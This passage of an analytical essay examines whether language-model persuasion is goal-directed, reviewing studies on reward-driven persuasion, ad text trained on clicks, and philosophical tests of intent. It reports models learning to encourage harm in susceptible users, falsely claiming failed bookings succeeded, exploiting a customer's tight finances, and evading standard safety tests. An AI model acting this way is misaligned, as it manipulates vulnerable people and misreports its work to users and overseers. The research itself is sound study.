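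choose the *r* with the highest E[change | *h*, *r*]

The middle expression is the expected average change in belief or behaviour when listeners with history *h* receive reply *r*. Suppose a system has three possible replies to two listeners who oppose the driving charge: the woman whose mother works nights and a man whose son has asthma. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Change in the woman | Change in the man | Average |
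|---|---|---|---|
| Driving is free at night | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| The charge will make the air cleaner | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| The revenue will pay for buses | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

If both have explained their worries, the rule picks the reply about free nights for her and the one about cleaner air for him, for an average gain of 10.5 points. If both have written only that they oppose the charge, their histories are the same, so the rule picks the reply about buses for both. The gain is then 7.5 points, because a different reply would have moved each of them more. If the reply about buses moved her by 13 points and him by 10, the rule would pick it for both, whatever their histories contained. Selection by effect therefore produces tailoring only when the best reply differs between listeners and their histories distinguish them.

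The rule can also discourage questions. Asking the woman what worries her doesn't change her rating, so a system that counts only the immediate change will never ask. The system has to count the change over the whole conversation to measure a question's value.

### Choosing at the time, or trained earlier

The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments applied the rule when a reply was needed, by scoring candidates. Developers can instead apply it during training, by rewarding replies that had large effects so that the model writes similar ones more often. The trained model then need not estimate any effect when it writes a reply. Similarly, a shop assistant who has learned that mentioning the guarantee helps sell fridges may keep mentioning it without thinking about sales.

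This difference matters if the operator replaces the scorer with one that rewards *lower* support for the charge. A system that applies the rule when it replies reverses at once, while a model that only acquired habits from the old rewards keeps them until someone retrains it. Effects on listeners explain the choice of words in both cases, but only the first system has to predict those effects during the conversation. This doesn't settle whether such a trained disposition counts as an intention.

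### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has trained a model this way, using clicks on advertisements as the measure of effect. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text, and they choose which ones to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used about 7 million pairs of older advertisements that differed only in their text. Each version had at least 2,000 views. They trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate, then trained AdLlama, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

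The trial ran from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. Half got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase. The reward model used to train AdLlama picked the better text in only 57% of new pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

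This training contained no information about individual readers. The reward model learned from click rates pooled over thousands of people, so AdLlama could learn only what works on average, like the reply about buses. Only the advertiser's targeting or Facebook's delivery system could have matched an advertisement to a particular reader. Some of the gain may come from the number of versions rather than better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran 19.9 versions on average instead of 16.8, which gave the delivery system more to choose from.

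With too much training, AdLlama's text became repetitive or irrelevant even though the reward model's scores kept rising, because the training had begun to exploit errors in the reward model's predictions. The researchers chose an earlier version with the help of a second reward model and some human ratings.

### Treating two users in a hundred differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model that could tell users apart. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it counsel users tempted to gamble, drink, steal or turn violent. Another language model played these users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both,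 and repeated the process.

Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. User profiles, which stood in for the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions, described this susceptible minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage that behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

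The majority was safe because encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is likely enough to be susceptible. Suppose it raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. The chance that the user is susceptible must then be above 60%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a cue has to be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. The profiles probably contained cues nearly this distinctive, because the researchers had written them to separate the two groups.

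In later experiments, Williams and colleagues varied the cues:

- When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of gullible users.
- Without profiles, the model could use differences in how people wrote. When these were subtle, it struggled after one message but had no trouble after two.
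- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

The colour experiment is a very pure case of an associative listener model. The language model only had to link red with a high rating, without any idea of why someone would welcome encouragement to gamble. However, half the users in these later experiments were susceptible. With the ratings assumed above, a cue then needs to be only 1.5 times as common among susceptible users as among the others, so the results don't show that subtle cues would be enough to identify susceptible users when they are only 2% of the total.

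The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and quite often it planned to manipulate users for their supposed good. That would fit a habit learned in training better than a calculation of how the next reply will be rated, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reaches an answer.

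Neither of the two main remedies worked well. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful counselling, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in one environment it replaced one harmful behaviour with another. There the chatbot tried to book flights or tickets with a tool that always failed, and it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

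Public tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A test that averages over typical prompts will rarely include the cue that triggers the behaviour.

### Adding an estimate of what the opponent thinks

In the experiments above, any model of the listener had to emerge from training. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) gives the persuader one. Before each turn, the persuader lists three likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener agrees with each objection, and the estimates go into the persuader's prompt.

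The listener during training was another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward for each turn was the rise in the listener's agreement divided by the most it could have risen. Moving the listener from 40% to 55% agreement therefore earns 15/60, or 0.25, while moving it from 80% to 90% earns 10/20, or 0.5. This favours strengthening a view that the listener already partly holds.

The table shows how much a persuader built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B raised agreement, in points out of 100, averaged over three collections of debate topics.

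| Persuader | Listener used in training | Llama-3.1-8B as listener | Phi-4 as listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained on effect alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained on effect, with estimates | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

The estimates added 4.5 points against the listener used in training. The untrained model's effect stayed at 8.2 points when it was given them, and GPT-4o's rose only from 10.2 to 11.7. When Han and colleagues took the estimates away from the trained persuader, its effect fell from 19.2 to 14.5. So the persuader had learned to use information about its listener that it had previously ignored. In MindGames, o3 used revealed beliefs well without special training, so a stronger model may not need this training.

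This is the clearest example so far of a system with both a listener model and selection by effect, although engineers built in both. Oddly, a version trained with the objections but without the estimates reached only 11.9 points, less than the version trained with neither, so differences between training runs may account for part of the benefit. The experiment also lacks a false-profile control like the one in the charity study, which here would give the persuader estimates for a different listener.

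Cheng and You, in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), improved a small persuader model by training it against a simulated listener, though it still performed worse than the leading models. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader against resistant listener models, rewarding it after every turn based on the listener model's probabilities. It did better than a persuader rewarded only for the final outcome. Nobody can read such probabilities from a human listener, so training on people would have to rely on ratings, clicks or purchases.

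### Are simulated users too easy to exploit?

These models may have learned to exploit other language models, which might reward replies that few people would. In the table, the persuader became less persuasive to Phi-4 after training on effect alone, so some of what it had learned was specific to the training listener. A persuader built on Llama-3.2-3B, however, improved against all three listeners. Moore and colleagues also found that simulated listeners can reward mere repetition.

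Han and colleagues had people read 100 of the conversations and guess the listener's final attitude. Their guesses matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. This agreement shows that the listener's stated attitude fits what it wrote, but not that the same arguments would persuade a person.

Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users needn't resemble most people. If even a small share of real users reward harmful replies, a model can learn through training to find those users. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative test, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge it.

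The reply establishes that susceptible users can be rare, but not that a model could recognise them in practice. Real users don't come with a profile describing them as gullible, and someone who rewards encouragement one day may want sound advice the next. With less reliable cues and ratings, the calculation above could easily show that targeting a 2% minority isn't worthwhile. Wen's experiment supports the claim that training can exploit human error, but the model didn't have to pick out a susceptible minority of evaluators. No one seems to have repeated the training by Williams and colleagues with real users, which would be expensive and, in a counselling setting, hard to justify ethically.

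### Training on changes of mind in real people

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used measured changes in people's attitudes as training data and then tested the results on 835 Americans. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developer had reduced its tendency to refuse requests. The first stage trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly because it still refused to write persuasively. The second trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favor the one that had changed a reader's rating more.

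Each participant read texts on ten political issues, all written by the same model and personalised to a profile. A control group read one neutral sentence per issue. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage alone. Selecting replies by their effect on people added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

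Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse, that selecting replies helped and imitation didn't. One possible reason is that their reward model had access to what the listener had written. The pairs in the newer study contained a claim and two arguments but nothing about the reader, so a model trained on them could learn only what works on average. If different readers rated the two arguments, one may also have been rated better just because its reader was easier to persuade. And since both later stages used the same collection of arguments, the model had little new to learn in the third.

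The study doesn't rule out a useful gain either. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the 95% interval for the third stage runs from −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. It is also puzzling that GPT-4's personalised arguments changed attitudes no more than a neutral sentence, since its messages have moved people by several points in other experiments. Because every model's text was personalised, the study can't show what personalisation contributed. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

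### What human approval rewards

Developers don't usually train ordinary assistants to change beliefs. They commonly have paid raters compare replies, train a reward model on the raters' choices, and train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The rule has the same form, with approval in place of change: E[approval | *h*, *r*].

The replies people approve of are often not the ones that would change their minds, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. Williams and colleagues designed another environment in which users asked political questions. The model learned to infer each user's opinion from the question and strongly endorse it. This is tailoring, but it would give the woman who opposes the driving charge more reasons to oppose it.

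Approval can also depend on what someone believes. The simulated customers gave good ratings because they thought they had a booking, so training for approval rewarded the model for creating a false belief. Training could similarly reward an assistant for creating false beliefs in raters who can't check its answers.

Whether an assistant can learn to tailor its replies to individuals also depends on who gives the approval. When a paid rater judges someone else's conversation, the assistant has no information about the rater and can learn only what pleases raters on average, much as AdLlama learned what attracts clicks. When users give the approval themselves, the assistant can use their messages and stored profiles to predict what each of them will reward. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and recent disclosures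 have linked such feedback to flattery. The conditions for targeting individuals therefore exist outside the laboratory, but the training experiments can't show whether any particular assistant has learned to do it.

More recent work has tested existing assistants by giving them an aim in the prompt. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then told the model to promote the other one. Across nine open models, the share of replies that pushed this other option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. It reached 69.3% when the prompt also promised 100 points for success and told the model to reason about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. That prompt is close to an instruction to apply the selection rule. But describing the goal as approved company policy was enough to raise the share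 to 62.5%, so the extra effect may come from more forceful wording.

The same study tested whether models used a customer's vulnerability against her. In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. When told to promote the voucher, the model recommended it "considering how tight things are right now". In the open models, telling them to promote an option increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said they were short of money than for those who said money was no problem. The difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than knowledgeable ones.

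The voucher reply is clearly tailored, but it reflects poor reasoning about this customer, who is short of money and needs the refund. A model that has to recommend the voucher and has just read about her finances may only be joining the two in a plausible sentence, as we would expect on the fluent response reading. Such replies could still persuade people, and training on approval might not discourage them. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

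One of the 15 models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the prompt. Most of the others pushed it when openly told to, and the Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

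## When influence counts as goal-directed

When a model pushes a customer towards the operator's option, whether it has an aim depends partly on how it chooses its words and partly on what counts as an aim. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria, and a model can meet one and fail another in the same conversation.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals if that helps us predict what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises this as asking whether we can usefully understand the system's behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective.

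A persuading model passes this test easily. Knowing that the operator wants support for the driving charge, we can predict that the model will answer the woman's worry about her mother in a way that favours the charge. But we could predict the same from the fact that people usually answer objections. Knowing the goal is only informative if it lets us predict something we couldn't predict from ordinary writing habits, such as the model leaving out a fact that would put off this particular listener.

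Kenton and colleagues argue that a system's actual behaviour is not enough to identify a goal. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it heads left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left, whereas the rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

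A thermostat doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the finished program generally doesn't.

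Language models don't fit neatly into either group. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but the models can respond to new information in the prompt. A model told that the council has abolished free night driving can stop using it as an argument without being retrained.

### The same reply with different intentions

An action can have many effects, and an agent may have wanted only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the system had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway,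 he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

For a single reply, the criterion looks like this. Let *a* be the reply the system gave, *a′* another reply it could have given, *Y* a set of outcomes and *U* the value of the result to the system. The system intended *Y* if, for some *a′*,

E[U | *a*] ≤ E[U | *a′*, with *Y* fixed at what *a* would cause]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. E means the expected value. The full definition compares policies, which are rules for acting on what the system observes, and also specifies the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed.

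Suppose the reply about free nights raises the woman's support rating from 35 to 50, while a reply about cleaner air would have raised it only to 38. Two systems both send the reply about free nights. One values only that rating. The other, like the good librarian mentioned earlier, values only whether she knows the charging hours, which is worth 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't.

| Reply | Outcome that is guaranteed | Value to the rating-seeker | Value to the librarian |
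|---|---|---|---|
| Free nights | None | 50 | 1 |
| Cleaner air | None | 38 | 0 |
| Cleaner air | Her rating reaches 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cleaner air | She learns the hours | At least 50 | 1 |

If her rating were certain to reach 50 anyway, the rating-seeker would no longer need the argument about free nights, so it intended to raise her rating. It also intended her to learn the hours, as a means to that end. For the librarian, the higher rating was a side effect. The two systems sent the same words and had the same persuasive effect, but with different intentions.

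Researchers can't read *U* off a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. Here, they could tell the model that the woman will rate her support at 50 whatever it writes, although she still thinks her mother will have to pay. The librarian would still tell her the hours, but the rating-seeker would have no reason to.

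But the rating-seeker would have no reason to leave the hours out either, and a language model might mention them from habit. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test gives the right answer for a system that always does what is best for its goal and keeps its original action only if that action is strictly better, but language models may not behave this way. One solution would be to tell the model in both conditions to write as little as possible, which gives it a reason to drop anything that doesn't serve its aim.

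### Incentives and understanding

A system's training can reward influence even if the system never plans to influence anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would help it obtain reward. For example, a recommender system may benefit from making its users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues expect such incentives to be common in systems that can easily influence people and rare in systems whose outputs hardly affect anyone.

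Intent requires more than an incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. AdLlama's training created an incentive by rewarding text likely to attract clicks, but nothing suggests that AdLlama plans for clicks as it writes. A reasoning model that works out which fact will change a listener's choice comes much closer to intent, if its written reasoning determines its reply.

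The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach a shared understanding through claims that others can accept or challenge, from strategic action, in which they try to succeed by calculating how others will respond. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies this distinction to language models without assuming that they have subjective states, but its experiment examines how models write when they are observed, not persuasion.

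The reply about free nights is true and relevant, so it could be either kind of action. The difference would be clearer if the woman wrote that her mother starts work at 5 p.m., when the charge still applies. A speaker who wanted her to understand the plan would tell her that her mother would have to pay, while a strategic speaker might change the subject to buses.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used Habermas's theory to study how three older models replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often with the words "I understand your perspective". In 83 of 100 comparisons, crowdworkers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human comment that had actually done so.

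These labels describe what the wording conveys, and a strategic speaker would also have reason to express trust. A phrase that appears in almost every reply can't depend much on the listener. GPT-3.5 did adapt in another way, as it was more likely than successful human commenters to answer supportive posts with support and informative posts with information. But it could have been just continuing in the style of the post.

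### How fully a system uses its abilities

A system may fail to achieve a goal because it isn't able to, which says little about whether it has the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this ambiguity by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

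A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it used that ability fully. Most of the eight models built shorter towers than the simulation predicted, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

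We can roughly apply the formula to MindGames, the persuasion game with hidden beliefs. o1-preview won about 20% of the standard games and 80% when it had to choose its moves from an explicit list. If 80% reflects its ability and 10% is chance, its goal-directedness was (20 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 0.14. This estimate is based on very few games, and o1-preview may have learned what to ask from the list. In that case, its unaided ability was lower and its goal-directedness higher.

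This measure tests how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, so it can't show whether the model would pursue that goal without the assignment.

### Playing a persuader

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think of a chatbot as playing a character. The opening text, which the user doesn't see, describes the character, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. On this view, the character may want the woman to support the charge, but the model has no wishes about it.

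Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate this. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object is and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different one. Similarly, a model that asks the woman about her family may have no plan for using what she tells it. They note that a model could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models now write a similar monologue before they reply, so they could commit to a persuasive strategy too.

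Role-play can still produce well-tailored persuasion. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to mislead each customer about a different fact. A convincing performance may therefore require both listener modelling and steering. Shanahan and colleagues deny, however, that the intention to deceive literally belongs to the model.

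They developed this view for models without post-training and were unsure how well it would apply to models with it. Nearly all the persuaders in the experiments described earlier had some post-training, which may give a model tendencies that persist across characters.

### Five tests

These criteria suggest five tests of whether a persuader has an aim.

| Test | What a persuader with an aim would do | Result |
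|---|---|---|
| Does the argument change when the listener's state changes? | Drop the point about free nights if the woman's mother moves to day shifts | Met when the text reveals the change |
| Does the model seek missing information? | Ask the woman why she opposes the charge | Mostly unmet in models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Does it switch after failure? | Try the night buses if free driving doesn't persuade her | Untested with controlled failures |
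| Does it stop on success? | Stop arguing once she supports the charge | Met in a word game, untested for opinions |
| Does it pursue the aim uninstructed? | Argue for the charge when she only asks about the hours | Met in isolated cases, probably because of post-training |

Passing the first test is weak evidence of an aim, because a model that merely writes fluently would also change its response when the text changes. The most convincing results come from cases where the right choice is less obvious from the text. When the prompt included the listener's preferences, o3 usually disclosed facts that suited them, even though the preferences varied from game to game. Models trained on simulated users' ratings also learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly in the users who rewarded that encouragement.

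On the second test, o3 usually failed to elicit hidden preferences in time to use them. The results with blocks suggest that this weakness isn't specific to persuasion. Everitt and colleagues cite three other papers in which models failed to ask clarifying questions. A model that is bad at gathering information could still have an aim and pursue it poorly.

Evidence on switching after failure is indirect. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models attempt persuasion, using a simulated listener who initially disagreed. Over ten turns, attempts became less frequent as conversations drifted into side topics or flattery. A persuader with a firm aim should keep trying while the listener still disagrees, but the researchers didn't track the listener's belief in these conversations, so some of the decline could have come after the model succeeded.

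For the fourth test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked for breakfast ideas, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it praised the apple and went back to hinting. The apple version shows that GPT-4 wasn't just agreeing with any fruit the user mentioned.

These were single demonstrations, though, and we would also expect a fluent speaker to drop the hint, since it would be odd to hint at a word someone has just said. A better test would make it natural to keep arguing after the goal is met. For example, the woman could say that she now supports the charge but still has questions about traffic and noise. If the model's only goal were to win her support, answering them at length would no longer serve it.

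A prompt change meant to guarantee an outcome can also affect the model's behaviour in other ways. In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that naming it made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. A persuader might similarly change its argument because a sentence added to guarantee success also mentions a new topic.

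### Attempts without an instruction

Kowal and colleagues count a message as a persuasion attempt if its apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. GPT-4o classified the messages and agreed with human raters on 84% of a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. This method is close to the intentional stance, because GPT-4o infers each message's goal from the conversation text, without looking inside the model that wrote it.

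The test covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to incitement to murder. Every model attempted persuasion on the harmless topics. Across 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times, but it refused every time a user asked for direct help with the same acts. If its goal were to get people to commit these acts, it would be hard to explain why it refused to help them. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was following an instruction to persuade and its safeguards didn't detect the harm.

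Later models differ greatly by developer in how readily they comply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade. So developers can influence which aims a model will accept from an operator. But both evaluations instruct the model to persuade, so they can't show whether it would try to persuade anyone on its own.

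In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) studied everyday conversations in which people wanted information or advice. Models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of them, mostly logic and quantitative evidence. But good advice includes reasons, and the librarian who tells the woman about the charging hours would use such strategies too. To show that a model has an aim, researchers would need evidence that it consistently pushes people towards an outcome, even when their situation is a reason not to.

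Training can make uninstructed persuasion more common. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) compares two ways of giving a model certain personality traits. Editing its activations didn't reliably make it persuade more without being instructed to, but training it on examples did. Training on persuasive text about harmless topics could also make a model more likely to persuade on controversial and harmful ones. This spread could reflect a general aim to change minds or a habit of writing persuasively.

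If a model has an aim of its own, that aim should also show up across different situations. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found no stable tendency to manipulate; each model's behaviour depended on the task. In tasks where manipulating meant misrepresenting future actions, the main influences were rewards for doing it and how permissive the user was. This is evidence against a general drive to manipulate people, but we would also expect a system that pursues whatever goal the task provides to respond to rewards.

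Researchers can also supply a goal and leave the method to the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies involving 10,101 people. In one condition, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative techniques. If it used them anyway, that would suggest that it can choose how to pursue a goal, even though the goal came from the researchers.

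The clearest cases of models pursuing aims they weren't given involve safety and accuracy. In another of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 insisted that the user call for emergency help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the causal criterion, GPT-4 intended to get the user medical attention, although nobody had asked it to persuade them. GPT-5.2 even argued against conspiracy theories when the operator had told it to promote them.

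Both models probably acquired these tendencies in post-training. The tendencies show that the operator's prompt isn't the only possible source of an aim, though they don't show that a model will develop aims nobody trained into it.

### Three views of the same persuader

People who believe that the model steers the listener can point to how it handles unfamiliar problems. o3's training text probably didn't contain the exact combination of preferences and facts in a given game, yet o3 often worked out which facts to disclose and which to withhold. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that leading models use strategies consistent with Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about which information a persuader should reveal to a listener who updates her beliefs rationally. On this view, it doesn't matter that the model learned by predicting text, because predicting what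 a skilled persuader will write next may require working out what would persuade the listener.

Others hold that the model responds fluently and only appears to steer. The people who wrote the persuasive text in its training data often chose their words for their effect, so a model that imitates them will produce arguments that look chosen for their effect too. This explains why models argue well when the listener states her objection but often fail to ask about it when she doesn't. It also explains why a model made the poor argument that the listener should take the airline voucher because money was tight, though people with real aims make poor arguments too.

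According to the third view, the aim belongs to the person giving instructions or to the system as a whole. One sentence from an operator could make GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory, so the operator's aim explains the direction of the argument better than any aim of GPT-4o's. In the experiments with a reward model, only the writer and the scorer together selected replies by their predicted effect. With AdLlama, the training process responded to clicks. Kenton and colleagues' account of the thermostat supports this view, although a language model can adapt during a conversation in ways a thermostat can't.

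### Disagreements about facts and about words

The first two views differ on the factual question of whether the model predicts the effects of possible replies and uses those predictions to choose one. If it does, its reply should change when the outcome is guaranteed whatever it says, even if the topic stays the same. Editing its estimate of an argument's effect should also change whether it uses that argument. If it only responds fluently, neither intervention should change its reply much, except by altering the topic or style of the text.

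Behaviour alone may not show whether influence is goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, because a system with other goals may also have reason to behave well. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with tests of the model's internal representations. For persuasion, this would mean checking whether a model that stops arguing also represents the listener as convinced.

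The dispute between the first and third views is mostly about words. Suppose everyone agrees that the model chose the argument about free nights because it predicted that this argument would raise support the most, and that it chose on this basis only because the operator had told it to. One person might say that the model has an aim it received from the operator, and another that the operator has an aim and the model carries it out. These descriptions needn't imply any difference in the conversation with the woman. We ordinarily say that a paid canvasser is trying to raise money, even if she wouldn't do so without the job. But she can also quit if she decides the charity is a bad one, and people who think an aim requires that ability will be reluctant to say the model has one.

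Much the same applies to role-play. If the character chooses its arguments by their expected effect, some process in the model must be making that choice, and the woman hears the same arguments whether or not we call it acting. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction starts to look moot when a role-played agent has real effects.

How stable the role is remains a factual question. An aim that depends on the character should weaken as the conversation gives the model reasons to play a different character. Two findings fit this prediction: persuasion attempts declined over ten turns, and GPT-4o drifted into debunking a conspiracy theory in conversations where it had to promote the theory truthfully. An aim that post-training has made part of the model should survive a change of character. Researchers could test this by having GPT-5.2 play a series of committed conspiracy theorists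 and checking whether it keeps returning to the evidence against their theories.
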